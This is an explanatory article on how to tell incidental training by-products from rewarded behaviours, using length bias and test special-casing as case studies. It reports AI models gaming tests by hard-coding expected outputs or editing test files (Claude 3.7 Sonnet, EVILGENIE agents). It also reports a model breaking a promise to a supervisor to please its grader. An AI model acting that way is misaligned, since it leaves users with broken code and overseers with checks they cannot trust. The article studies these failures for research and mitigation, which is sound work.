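# When a learned AI behaviour counts as a by-product: the training objective versus the developer's intent

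## Two questions about a learned behaviour: did training reward it, and did anyone want it?

In machine learning, a by-product of training is a behaviour that becomes more common during training even though it did nothing to raise the model's score. People also use the word loosely for anything a model does that its developers did not want. The two uses often cover the same behaviour, but not always. A chatbot that pads its answers, or a coding model whose programs work only on the tests, may be producing exactly the outputs that scored best. If so, the behaviour is a by-product only in the loose sense. The difference matters when repairing the model, because an engineer who mistakes a rewarded behaviour for an accident will probably leave the reward unchanged, and the next round of training will bring the behaviour back.

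### How training makes some outputs more likely

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so one can think of the model as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt. Researchers call this rule the policy. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, which makes some outputs more probable and others less.

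In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After this stage, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It adds George W. Bush, then continues into executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. Developers use two further methods to turn such a model into an assistant.

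In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example outputs and train the model to imitate them. For each token of an example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and each update lowers the loss by making the token more probable. The calculation treats all tokens alike, so if the example answers open with a greeting, training makes the greeting more probable along with the facts.

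In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. An update then makes outputs that scored well more likely and outputs that scored badly less likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code, or from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences between answers. One common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores several outputs to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. If eight of ten programs score 1 and two score 0, the average is 0.8, so each passing program gets a weight of +0.2 in the update and each failing one gets −0.8. Many versions then divide these weights by the spread of the scores. When all ten programs score the same, every weight is zero, so the prompt doesn't change the model.

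Training usually assigns one reward to the whole output. If a program passes its tests, training reinforces every token equally, including tokens that had no bearing on the tests, which is one way by-products arise.

The score is also only a stand-in for what developers want. Lambert calls the reward signal in training from human feedback "at best a proxy objective". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, gives one reason, which is that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. For example, developers want a program that works on every input, but they reward a program for passing twenty tests because they believe that a program that passes will usually work. They are usually right, but a program that just stores the twenty answers also passes.

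### The two baselines and a causal test

One can compare a learned behaviour with both the training signal and the developer's intent. The training signal, or proxy objective, is what training scored or imitated, such as a particular reward or the loss on a particular dataset. Developer intent is what the people who built the system wanted it to do, whether or not they wrote it down.

Judged by developer intent, a behaviour is unintended if the developers neither wanted it nor aimed for it. The evidence is historical and includes specifications, public statements and what the developers did once they noticed the behaviour. This evidence can be incomplete, and a team may not have agreed on what it wanted.

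Whether training rewarded a behaviour is a causal question. The first step is to change an output that shows the behaviour so that it no longer does, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. If it does, and that difference in score is what made the behaviour more common, the behaviour was selected for. A behaviour is a by-product, relative to that training signal, if training made it more common even though showing it did not itself raise the score.

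Asking what drove the rise matters because the reward can favour a behaviour without having caused it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that treats training as a selection process, points out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of reward hacking that the reward would in theory favour. (Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.) The models never tried those tricks during training, so there was nothing to reinforce. If one of the tricks turns up later because somebody's fine-tuning examples contained it, the reward was not the cause, even if it would have scored the trick highly.

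The requirement to leave everything else as it was is also harder to meet than it looks. Deleting a comment from a program is a clean change, but it is difficult to make an essay less flattering while keeping its content, length and fluency, and a critic can always suspect that something else changed too.

### Ten programs

Suppose a developer asks a model for a program, samples ten attempts and runs a set of visible tests on them. Eight pass, and six of those solve the general problem. The other two are special-cased, meaning they return the expected answers for those tests and solve nothing else. Five of the eight passing programs, and neither of the failing ones, contain a decorative comment, such as a row of asterisks above the first function. The developer discards the two failures and fine-tunes the model on the eight that passed.

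Special-casing was in two of ten programs and is now in two of eight, so its share rises from 20% to 25%. The comment's share rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the share of general solutions rises from 60% to 75%. All three shares grew by a factor of 1.25 because none of these features occurs in a failing program. The frequencies alone therefore don't show which features helped programs pass.

Any of the five programs still passes the visible tests if its asterisks are deleted, but a special-cased program fails if its stored answers are deleted. Relative to those tests, special-casing was therefore selected for, and the asterisk comment was a by-product.

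The program would also still pass if a general solution replaced the stored answers, so the test always involves a comparison with some alternative. In this batch, both special-cased programs passed, as did six of the other eight. Special-casing had an advantage only because the other two failed. If the model had solved the problem properly every time it did not special-case, the developer would have kept all ten programs and the share of special-casing would have stayed at 20%. A test suite therefore favours special-casing most when honest attempts often fail.

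Whether a behaviour counts as a by-product depends on which training signal is meant, and the developer's procedure contains two. The tests determine which programs are kept, and the comment has no effect on their results. But the fine-tuning step then trains the model to imitate the kept programs token by token, including the comment, and a model that writes the comment 62.5% of the time has a lower loss than one that never does. The comment is therefore a by-product relative to the tests, even though the imitation loss selects for it. Someone who inspects only the fine-tuning data will find the comment there and may wrongly conclude that a person put it in on purpose.

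Training a model to imitate only its good outputs is called rejection sampling. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a version called RAFT, which trains only on positively rewarded samples, matched or beat more elaborate algorithms. But *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, beat the filtering method by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the set of prompts, on a synthetic counting task with one small model. Rejection sampling gives every kept example a weight of one, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains, whereas reinforcement learning can use all the samples and give the poor ones a negative weight. In the ten-program case, both methods favour the comment because the asterisks appear only in programs that passed.

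Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call features like the comment hitchhiker traits. They show that, for a feature that can be read off the output, the change in its average level exactly equals the covariance between the feature and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. In the example, that factor is 1.25 for a kept program and 0 for a discarded one, assuming that the model learns to match the kept programs exactly. The covariance is 0.125 for the comment and 0.05 for special-casing, which matches the rises of 12.5 and 5 percentage points given above. Because covariance measures association, the formula predicts the size of a rise but does not identify its cause.

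Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward function does not explicitly target. This is looser than the causal test. Special-casing would count as a hitchhiker because no test suite explicitly targets it, even though removing it changes the score. Their simplest experiment isolates a true by-product by design. They trained a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and rewarded it according to a hidden quality of the answers. They also gave the answers a trait that was correlated with quality but was not part of the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

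### Four combinations

Since the two baselines are independent, there are four cases.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected for** | A general solution that passes the tests | A special-cased program that passes the tests |
| **By-product** | Better results on logic puzzles after training on mathematics | The decorative comment |

A by-product can be welcome, although the term usually implies a complaint. Lambert reports that developers can train a pretrained model by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems and see it score higher on a range of reasoning tests, including a set of logic puzzles. If the training included no logic puzzles, solving them could not have raised the reward. The skill came along with something that did raise it, presumably the habit of working through a problem in steps, and the developers were glad to have it.

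Unintended by-products can be much worse than asterisks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites experiments in which training a model on overt reward hacking increased its misbehaviour on prompts unlike its training prompts. Training rewarded the hacking but not the misbehaviour on those other prompts.

A behaviour can change column without any change to the training run, because the column depends on what the developer wants. If the developer turns out to like lines of asterisks, the comment becomes intended, though it is still a by-product relative to the tests. The behaviour's row changes only when the training signal or the available alternatives change. For example, a larger set of hidden tests would remove the advantage of stored answers, regardless of what anyone wanted.

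### Selection of and selection for

The idea behind the causal test comes from the philosophy of biology. Elliott Sober introduced the distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* a trait in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Selection of a trait occurs when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it. Sober explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) that selection for a trait occurs when having it *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population.

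Sober illustrates the distinction with a child's sorting toy. Luque's *From Toys to Games* (2016) describes it as a stack of four platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom, and with balls of several sizes and colours on the top level. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the base. There is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because the holes sort the balls by size and not by colour. The decorative comment is like the green colour, in that it came along with the trait that was selected for.

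The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against this. He held that there could be selection for a trait only if some mind did the choosing or if there were general laws about which traits are fitter, and that natural selection involves neither. Sober replied that a claim about selection for a trait is a claim about causes, so causal facts are enough to make it true. He added that Fodor had conceded this point about the toy, where the structure of the mechanism determines what it sorts for. Sober's argument is the stronger one, and it is useful outside biology too. One can find out whether a test suite selected for special-casing by examining the tests and the programs, without knowing what the developers intended when they wrote the tests.

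Biologists can sometimes carry out the test by altering the trait directly. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which Andersson lengthened the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds by gluing on extra feathers, and those males had greater mating success. Soubki and colleagues present the long tail as a trait that only accompanies fitness, arguing that an artificial tail does not give a bird more surviving descendants. But the result they report suggests otherwise, at least for mating, because Andersson changed only the tail.

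Luque objects instead that the toy makes selection look like a filter. He imagines birds arriving on an island with plenty of food, where one pair metabolises twice as fast and breeds more. The fast type spreads even though nothing dies out. In his replacement for the toy, blue balls triple in each generation while red balls double, so after three rounds of copying there are 27 blue and 8 red. This process selects for whatever makes blue balls multiply faster, without discarding any balls. GRPO works more like this than like the ten-program filter, since it shifts probabilities up and down and seldom reduces one to zero. The causal test works for both the filter and the copying process.

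The other famous example comes from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's 1979 paper *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at right angles they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. The paper describes spandrels as "necessary architectural byproducts of mounting a dome on rounded arches", though each holds a mosaic that fits its shape so well that a visitor might suppose the architecture was designed around the mosaic. Gould and Lewontin were criticising biologists' habit of assuming that a feature arose for the use it now has. A tyrannosaur may well have used its tiny front legs for something, but that would not explain why they became so small.

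Green and small go together only by accident in one batch of balls, so painting some large balls green would break the link. Spandrels, however, follow from the geometry of a dome set on arches, so a builder who wants no spandrels has to give up the arches. Similarly, some by-products of training may disappear with a more varied set of samples, while others will remain as long as the rewarded skill does.

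### Where the comparison with evolution fails

The spandrels of St Mark's are a better analogy for an AI system than for an organism, because the building had designers. We can ask both whether its structure made the spandrels unavoidable and whether the architect wanted them. Only the first question applies to a widowbird, since nobody designed it. A trained model does have designers, so "by-product" can also mean a behaviour they did not intend, a meaning it never had in evolutionary biology. The term is therefore ambiguous when applied to AI unless the writer says whether the baseline is the training objective or the developer's intent.

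Breeding is a closer comparison. Soubki and colleagues open with Darwin's remark that a person who keeps selecting for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". But a breeder looks at the animals and chooses, while a developer usually selects with an automated score, applied many thousands of times with no person watching, so an unwanted feature can itself be what gets selected. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* stresses that companies also test a model before release and retrain it if they dislike the results, so their wishes act as a further round of selection on top of the reward.

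According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, one difference between AI training and natural selection is that pretraining on human text gives a model something like human concepts, including those of honesty and helpfulness, very early. Some habits therefore exist before the model receives any reward, which is another reason to establish that a behaviour became more common during reinforcement learning before attributing it to the reward.

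### Being rewarded is not the same as seeking reward

Both questions are about a behaviour's history. People often confuse them with a question about the model's aims, which is whether it is *trying* to get reward. Knowing that reward shaped the model is not enough to answer that question. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes an agent that gets reward only when it reaches a goal, which is also the only red object around. Training that selects for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so we cannot tell from the reward record which of these, if any, the agent ended up pursuing.

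Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how far a model represents its grader (the process that scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They note that a model can reliably score well without representing reward at all. So a program with stored answers doesn't prove reward-seeking. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point about reward hacking in general, which may come from a desire for reward, from a plan that needs a good score as a means to something else, or from a collection of narrow habits that happened to work in training.

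To test whether a model seeks reward, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the other copy. With a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. So models can come to seek reward, and this one appears to have become more inclined to do so as training went on.

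Højmark and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can introduce reward-seeking "as a side effect". They expect it to spread because following the grader's preferences scores well across many environments. If they are right, training selects for reward-seeking, and it is a side effect only in the sense that developers did not intend it.

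## Long answers: paid for by the reward model, or produced by the update rule

Language models often write longer answers after reinforcement learning. The added text includes useful detail and working as well as repetition and filler. This can happen for two reasons. A reward model may give longer answers higher scores, in which case training selects for length. Or the reward may not depend on length, but the formula that turns rewards into updates treats long and short answers differently. The resulting answers can look much the same, but correcting the formula won't fix a reward model that favours length, or vice versa.

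### From raters to reward model to policy

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. In the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 1 means 73%. If raters choose the longer answer more often than not, perhaps because it contains more information, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. Reinforcement learning then makes long answers more likely.

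In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured length at each of these stages. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm GRPO builds on, using three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 examples of long answers to open questions, labelled by human raters. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, with upvotes in place of ratings. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, which a language model generated from prompts that asked for good or bad ones.

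| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with reward model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

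To find how much of the gain came from length, they grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared average scores within each bin. If PPO had improved the answers in other ways, scores should have risen within the bins. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The within-bin figure is uncertain because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. They therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, and the share of the gain not due to length was still only 15%. The higher figure for Stack may partly reflect a limit on answer length, since answers there were already close to it.

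The length-only reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer scored 1 and a 78-token answer scored 0.5. Language models then judged the trained model's answers against the starting model's. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets.

The judges may favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but this can't be the whole explanation for the results. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave an average of 141 tokens on WebGPT and a win rate of only 48%. Training with the length-only reward produced shorter answers, at 118 tokens, which won 56% of the time. The team suggests that the penalty for departing from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.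 When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%. If they are right, the better content was a welcome by-product relative to the length reward.

### How a slight preference becomes a long answer

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the policy's answers more than doubled in length. On all three datasets, the policy's answers became longer than the average answer that people or programs had compared: 230 tokens against 169 on WebGPT, 257 against 236 on Stack, and 94 against 45 on RLCD.

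Part of the amplification happens in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tracked its confidence on each training pair and found that it learned little from most of them. In most of the pairs it predicted confidently, the preferred answer was the longer one, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. A few easy examples may therefore have taught it to rely on length far more than the raters did.

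Reinforcement learning amplifies the preference again. A rater only picks the better of two answers, whereas training keeps strengthening the preference as long as the score rises faster than the penalty for departing from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result for this kind of training. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

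In an invented example, scores depend only on length, the longer answer in each pair has 50 extra tokens, and raters choose it 55.7% of the time. To match that rate, the reward model must score the longer answer about 0.23 higher, or 0.0046 per extra token. If the starting model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 tokens, the best policy's average is longer by 30² × 0.0046/β. At β = 0.04, the value in the standard experiments above, the increase is about 103 tokens, or twice the gap between the answers that the raters saw. At β = 0.12, it is about 34 tokens. Singhal and colleagues tripled β in this way, and their WebGPT policy averaged 120 tokens instead of 230.

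The final length of a model's answers is therefore poor evidence of how long the raters wanted them to be, since it also depends on β and on how much the starting model's answers vary. So a preference dataset isn't safe to use just because it favours longer answers only slightly.

### Changing the length and keeping the content

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show whether the length or the information raised the score. Uneven accuracy, another common sign of length bias, has the same limitation. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained an ordinary reward model on conversations and found that its scores matched people's preferences on 80% of the pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 59% of those where they preferred the shorter one. The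 stricter, causal test is to change an answer's length, keep its content, and score it again.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) attempted this for length and four other features. A language model rewrote each answer to make it wordier, then rewrote the wordy version back into a plain one. The study compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that any traces of rewriting appeared on both sides. Four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from those of the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs. The features correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward models' preferences did not simply reflect human taste.

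However, the edits added some information as well as words. In the published example, the plain answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, which a reader might reasonably want to know.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, added a check for this problem. They had a language model lengthen or shorten answers by adding or cutting filler and redundant sentences, then used a classifier to remove rewrites whose meaning had changed. They counted a pair as length-biased if a reference reward model reversed its ranking in more than half of the comparisons with altered versions. This happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs, so the ranking of those pairs depended on length that the meaning did not require. The rate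 is probably lower for preference data in general, because they selected only pairs where the longer answer had won.

Newer reward models don't all prefer long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). Padding should not affect whether a reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one. An older model did no better than chance with the unpadded answers but usually chose the correct one once it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias, and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

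*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a 2026 comparison of reward models, found that all the models it examined still favoured the longer candidate on a set of ethical judgements, although adjusting for length changed their accuracy by no more than 0.03. Whether and how strongly a reward model selects for length has to be measured for each model and kind of prompt.

### When the formula treats long and short answers differently

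For mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This reward doesn't depend on length, but answers still get longer during training. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. Its responses lengthened steadily, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason at greater length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that some of the growth could come from a division in the GRPO formula.

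An answer's advantage, the weight GRPO gives it, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. If half of the attempts at a problem are correct, the average and the spread are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The formula then divides each answer's advantage by its length in tokens. A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.001, though both received a reward of 0.

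Each update therefore pushes down the probability of each token in the short wrong answer ten times as hard. Over many updates, short wrong answers become rare faster than long ones, so the wrong answers that remain are longer on average. The division has the opposite effect on correct answers, because each token in a correct answer of 100 tokens is reinforced ten times as strongly as each token in one of 1,000. GRPO thus favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a result that fits this account: a related training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

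Whether this length is a by-product depends on whether we compare it with the reward or the loss. It is a by-product relative to the reward, since adding 900 tokens of filler to a wrong answer leaves its reward at 0. But the updates reduce the loss, and training selects for length on that measure because the same filler shrinks the penalty on every token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes the division as something that "quietly rewards longer wrong answers". The explanation is sound, but an engineer who took "rewards" literally would inspect the reward function and find nothing there to fix.

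Liu and colleagues found that the PPO code in all five open-source projects they checked does the same division by length as GRPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every training sequence has the same fixed length.

One of the five projects was TRL, the software that Singhal and colleagues used in their 2023 experiments. Some of the growth in length they measured may therefore have come from the update rule rather than the reward models. The update rule is unlikely to be the main cause on Stack, though, because answers got shorter when the team kept PPO but trained the reward model on preferences balanced for length. The policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before reinforcement learning.

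Liu and colleagues corrected GRPO by dividing by a constant instead of by each answer's length, and by no longer dividing by the spread of rewards. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". With a constant of 1,000, every token of a wrong answer with advantage −1 gets a penalty of 0.001, however long the answer is. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with both versions. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter.

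Answers still got longer under the corrected update rule, Dr. GRPO, while the reward was rising. A likely reason is that writing out more steps helps the model reach correct answers, in which case the reward itself selects for those steps. The experiment doesn't settle this, because nobody shortened the working to see whether accuracy fell. In a separate analysis of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the team found that answers in which the model reconsidered its own work were not necessarily more accurate, so some of the extra reasoning may not have helped.

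### What the repairs achieved and what they cost

Balancing the preference data is the most direct way to remove length bias from a reward model. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where judges preferred the shorter answers it produced to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model agreed with raters on only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score was still 0.62 after balancing. The method seems to need data from which the reward model can learn something other than length.

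Another option is to add pairs that separate length from content. Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on about 412,000 such pairs and used it to train a policy. This policy's answers had an average length of 1,118, compared with 2,048 for a policy trained on the original reward model. Its win rate against a fixed opponent, corrected for the judge's preference for length, was 37%, compared with 19%. However, the original reward model had not caused the long answers. They came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning had raised the average length from 1,385 to 2,061, and PPO with the original reward model then left it almost unchanged.

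The new reward model no longer favoured longer answers, but it did no better than chance on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter one. It matched their choice 49% of the time, up from 25%. Bharadwaj and colleagues had less success with a similar method. Disagreement with human raters over length fell by only 3.4%, while disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

Zhao and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the relation between length and score, then trained the reward model to make its scores independent of that curve. The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200, with no clear trend after that. A fixed penalty per token assumes a straight line, so it would keep lowering the scores of long answers at lengths where this reward model no longer gave higher scores for length. After the correction, accuracy was 71% on pairs where people preferred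 the longer answer and 67% where they preferred the shorter one, but overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. When the reward model was used to pick the best of eight answers, the chosen answers averaged 146 tokens instead of 170 and had a slightly higher length-corrected win rate.

Developers can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between the model's internal activations for padded and concise answers, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the older model's bias towards long answers and the newer models' bias towards short ones, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark.

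A length penalty is simpler, since it leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts from the score for each token. When Singhal and colleagues tried one, training failed on two of the three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred them to the standard ones only 44% of the time.

Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length has a less visible side effect. They trained a small Llama model by GRPO with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence than its accuracy justified, and it answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty was responsible. Their explanation is that several superficial features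 raise the score, and when one of them is penalised, training makes more use of the others.

Scoring a fixed set of answers cannot detect this problem, because it appears only in what the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published methods for removing biases of this kind and concluded that none came with enough evidence that the bias was gone and had not just moved elsewhere. They recommend using the repaired reward model to train a policy or select answers, then checking the resulting answers for confidence and flattery as well as length.

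Correcting the loss was the simplest of these repairs, since Dr. GRPO changes only a few lines of code. Liu and colleagues report that it preserved accuracy while using fewer tokens. But it removes only the extra length that the division produced. If a reward model scores padded answers higher, those answers still have larger advantages, and the corrected formula still trains the policy to produce them.

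### When raters want longer answers

One objection is that people often want longer answers, so some of the length is intended. Zhao and colleagues, whose method aims to remove any relation between length and score, concede that people tend to rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which attempts to remove length bias overcorrected and made the resulting models worse.

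The objection is right about detail, but it concerns developer intent and doesn't change what the reward selected for. Researchers have set different targets for what a reward model should prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues want it to choose the wordier version as often as people do. Fein and colleagues accept some preference about length, as long as it never makes the model score a wrong answer above a correct one. Neither target requires scores to be unrelated to length, and a developer has to decide which, if either, describes the product they want.

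Raters' preferences are also only indirect evidence of what developers intend. A company may hire raters to learn which answers are helpful without wanting them to favour the longer of two answers that say the same thing. The makers of the newer reward models evidently did not want this preference, since they curated their data to remove it. The long wrong answers that GRPO's division produces are a simpler case, because no rater was involved and no developer asked for them.

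Even a developer who likes detail as much as the raters do might not want all the length that training adds. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and beat the starting model 56% of the time. The policy trained with the learned reward model averaged 230 tokens, almost twice as many, and beat it 58% of the time.

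## Special-casing of tests, with and without a reward for it

The developer's intent is clearer for special-casing than for long answers, since hardly anyone who asks for a program wants one that works only on the tests. It is harder to tell whether training rewarded the behaviour. The developer of one well-known model has blamed reinforcement learning for it, but in a 2025 experiment, training models on programs that contained no special-casing made it more common.

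### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published with the model in February 2025, has a short section on the model's "excessive focus on passing tests". The problem appeared in agentic coding, where a model edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps. Claude sometimes wrote code that special-cased the tests, usually by returning the values they expected, and sometimes edited the tests to match what its code produced.

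Claude rarely special-cased tests from the start. Typically, it wrote several general solutions, ran the tests, saw them fail and tried to debug the code. After repeated failures, it sometimes added special cases for the tests that kept failing. This was most likely when the tests had conflicting requirements or when Claude could not find a solution that covered every case. It often labelled the additions with a comment such as "special case for test XYZ".

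People who tried the model before its release did not notice the behaviour, because it was rare in normal use. Anthropic found it by running automated classifiers on training transcripts. In a separate check, the company searched the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts for signs of misconduct and found no special-casing. A model can therefore show no special-casing on ordinary prompts and still do it when it gets stuck on a hard programming task.

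Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It changed the training process before launch and reports that special-casing became much less frequent in typical use, but calls these mitigations partial. For the remaining cases, it advises developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for long cycles of editing and testing a single file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files.

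### Why tests pay for stored answers

A test checks a program's output, not how the program produced it. If the tests for a digit-sum program check that it returns 6 for 123 and 4 for 40, a program that contains only those two answers earns the same reward as one that adds the digits.

As in the ten-program example, special-casing gains an advantage only when honest attempts fail. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task. One special-cases the tests and passes, and the seven honest ones fail. GRPO gives the special-cased program a weight of +0.875 and each honest attempt −0.125, before any division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight attempts pass an easier task, each gets a weight of zero, even if some of them special-cased. The model therefore learns to special-case mainly from tasks it cannot otherwise solve.

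This fits the pattern Anthropic describes. If an attempt consists of four honest tries followed by a special case that passes, training reinforces the honest tries along with the special case. A model trained on many such attempts should try to solve the problem first and special-case when that fails. The comments that label special cases also fit. They are a by-product relative to the tests, like the asterisks in the ten-program example.

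Special-casing helps most when honest code cannot pass the tests. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, nine of which were ambiguous because the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. One problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For the first test, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent could hardly pass without copying that number from the test file.

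| Share of attempts with hard-coded answers | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

There were only nine ambiguous problems, so 44.4% means four programs, but the difference is large for all three agents. In a separate comparison that gave every model the same tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for reward hacking on the unambiguous problems, and Anthropic's later reasoning models did less of it. Gabor and colleagues warn that the later models might not be less prone to reward hacking, since a model that can solve more of the problems has less need to cheat on them and may still cheat on harder ones.

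### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the company published little of the evidence needed to check it. It did not report how often special-casing occurred before and after reinforcement learning, or what rewards special-cased programs received. It also did not describe the tests that determined the reward, which matters because storing the answers to visible tests would have earned no reward if the reward came from hidden ones.

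Anthropic also did not report an ablation, an experiment that repeats a procedure with one ingredient changed. A useful one would repeat the reinforcement learning with tests that special-cased programs fail, and check whether special-casing still became more common. Special-casing dropped after the mitigations, but this is weak evidence about its cause because Anthropic did not reveal what it had changed. New examples for supervised fine-tuning might have reduced special-casing even if the reward had not contributed to it.

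### Visible and held-out tests

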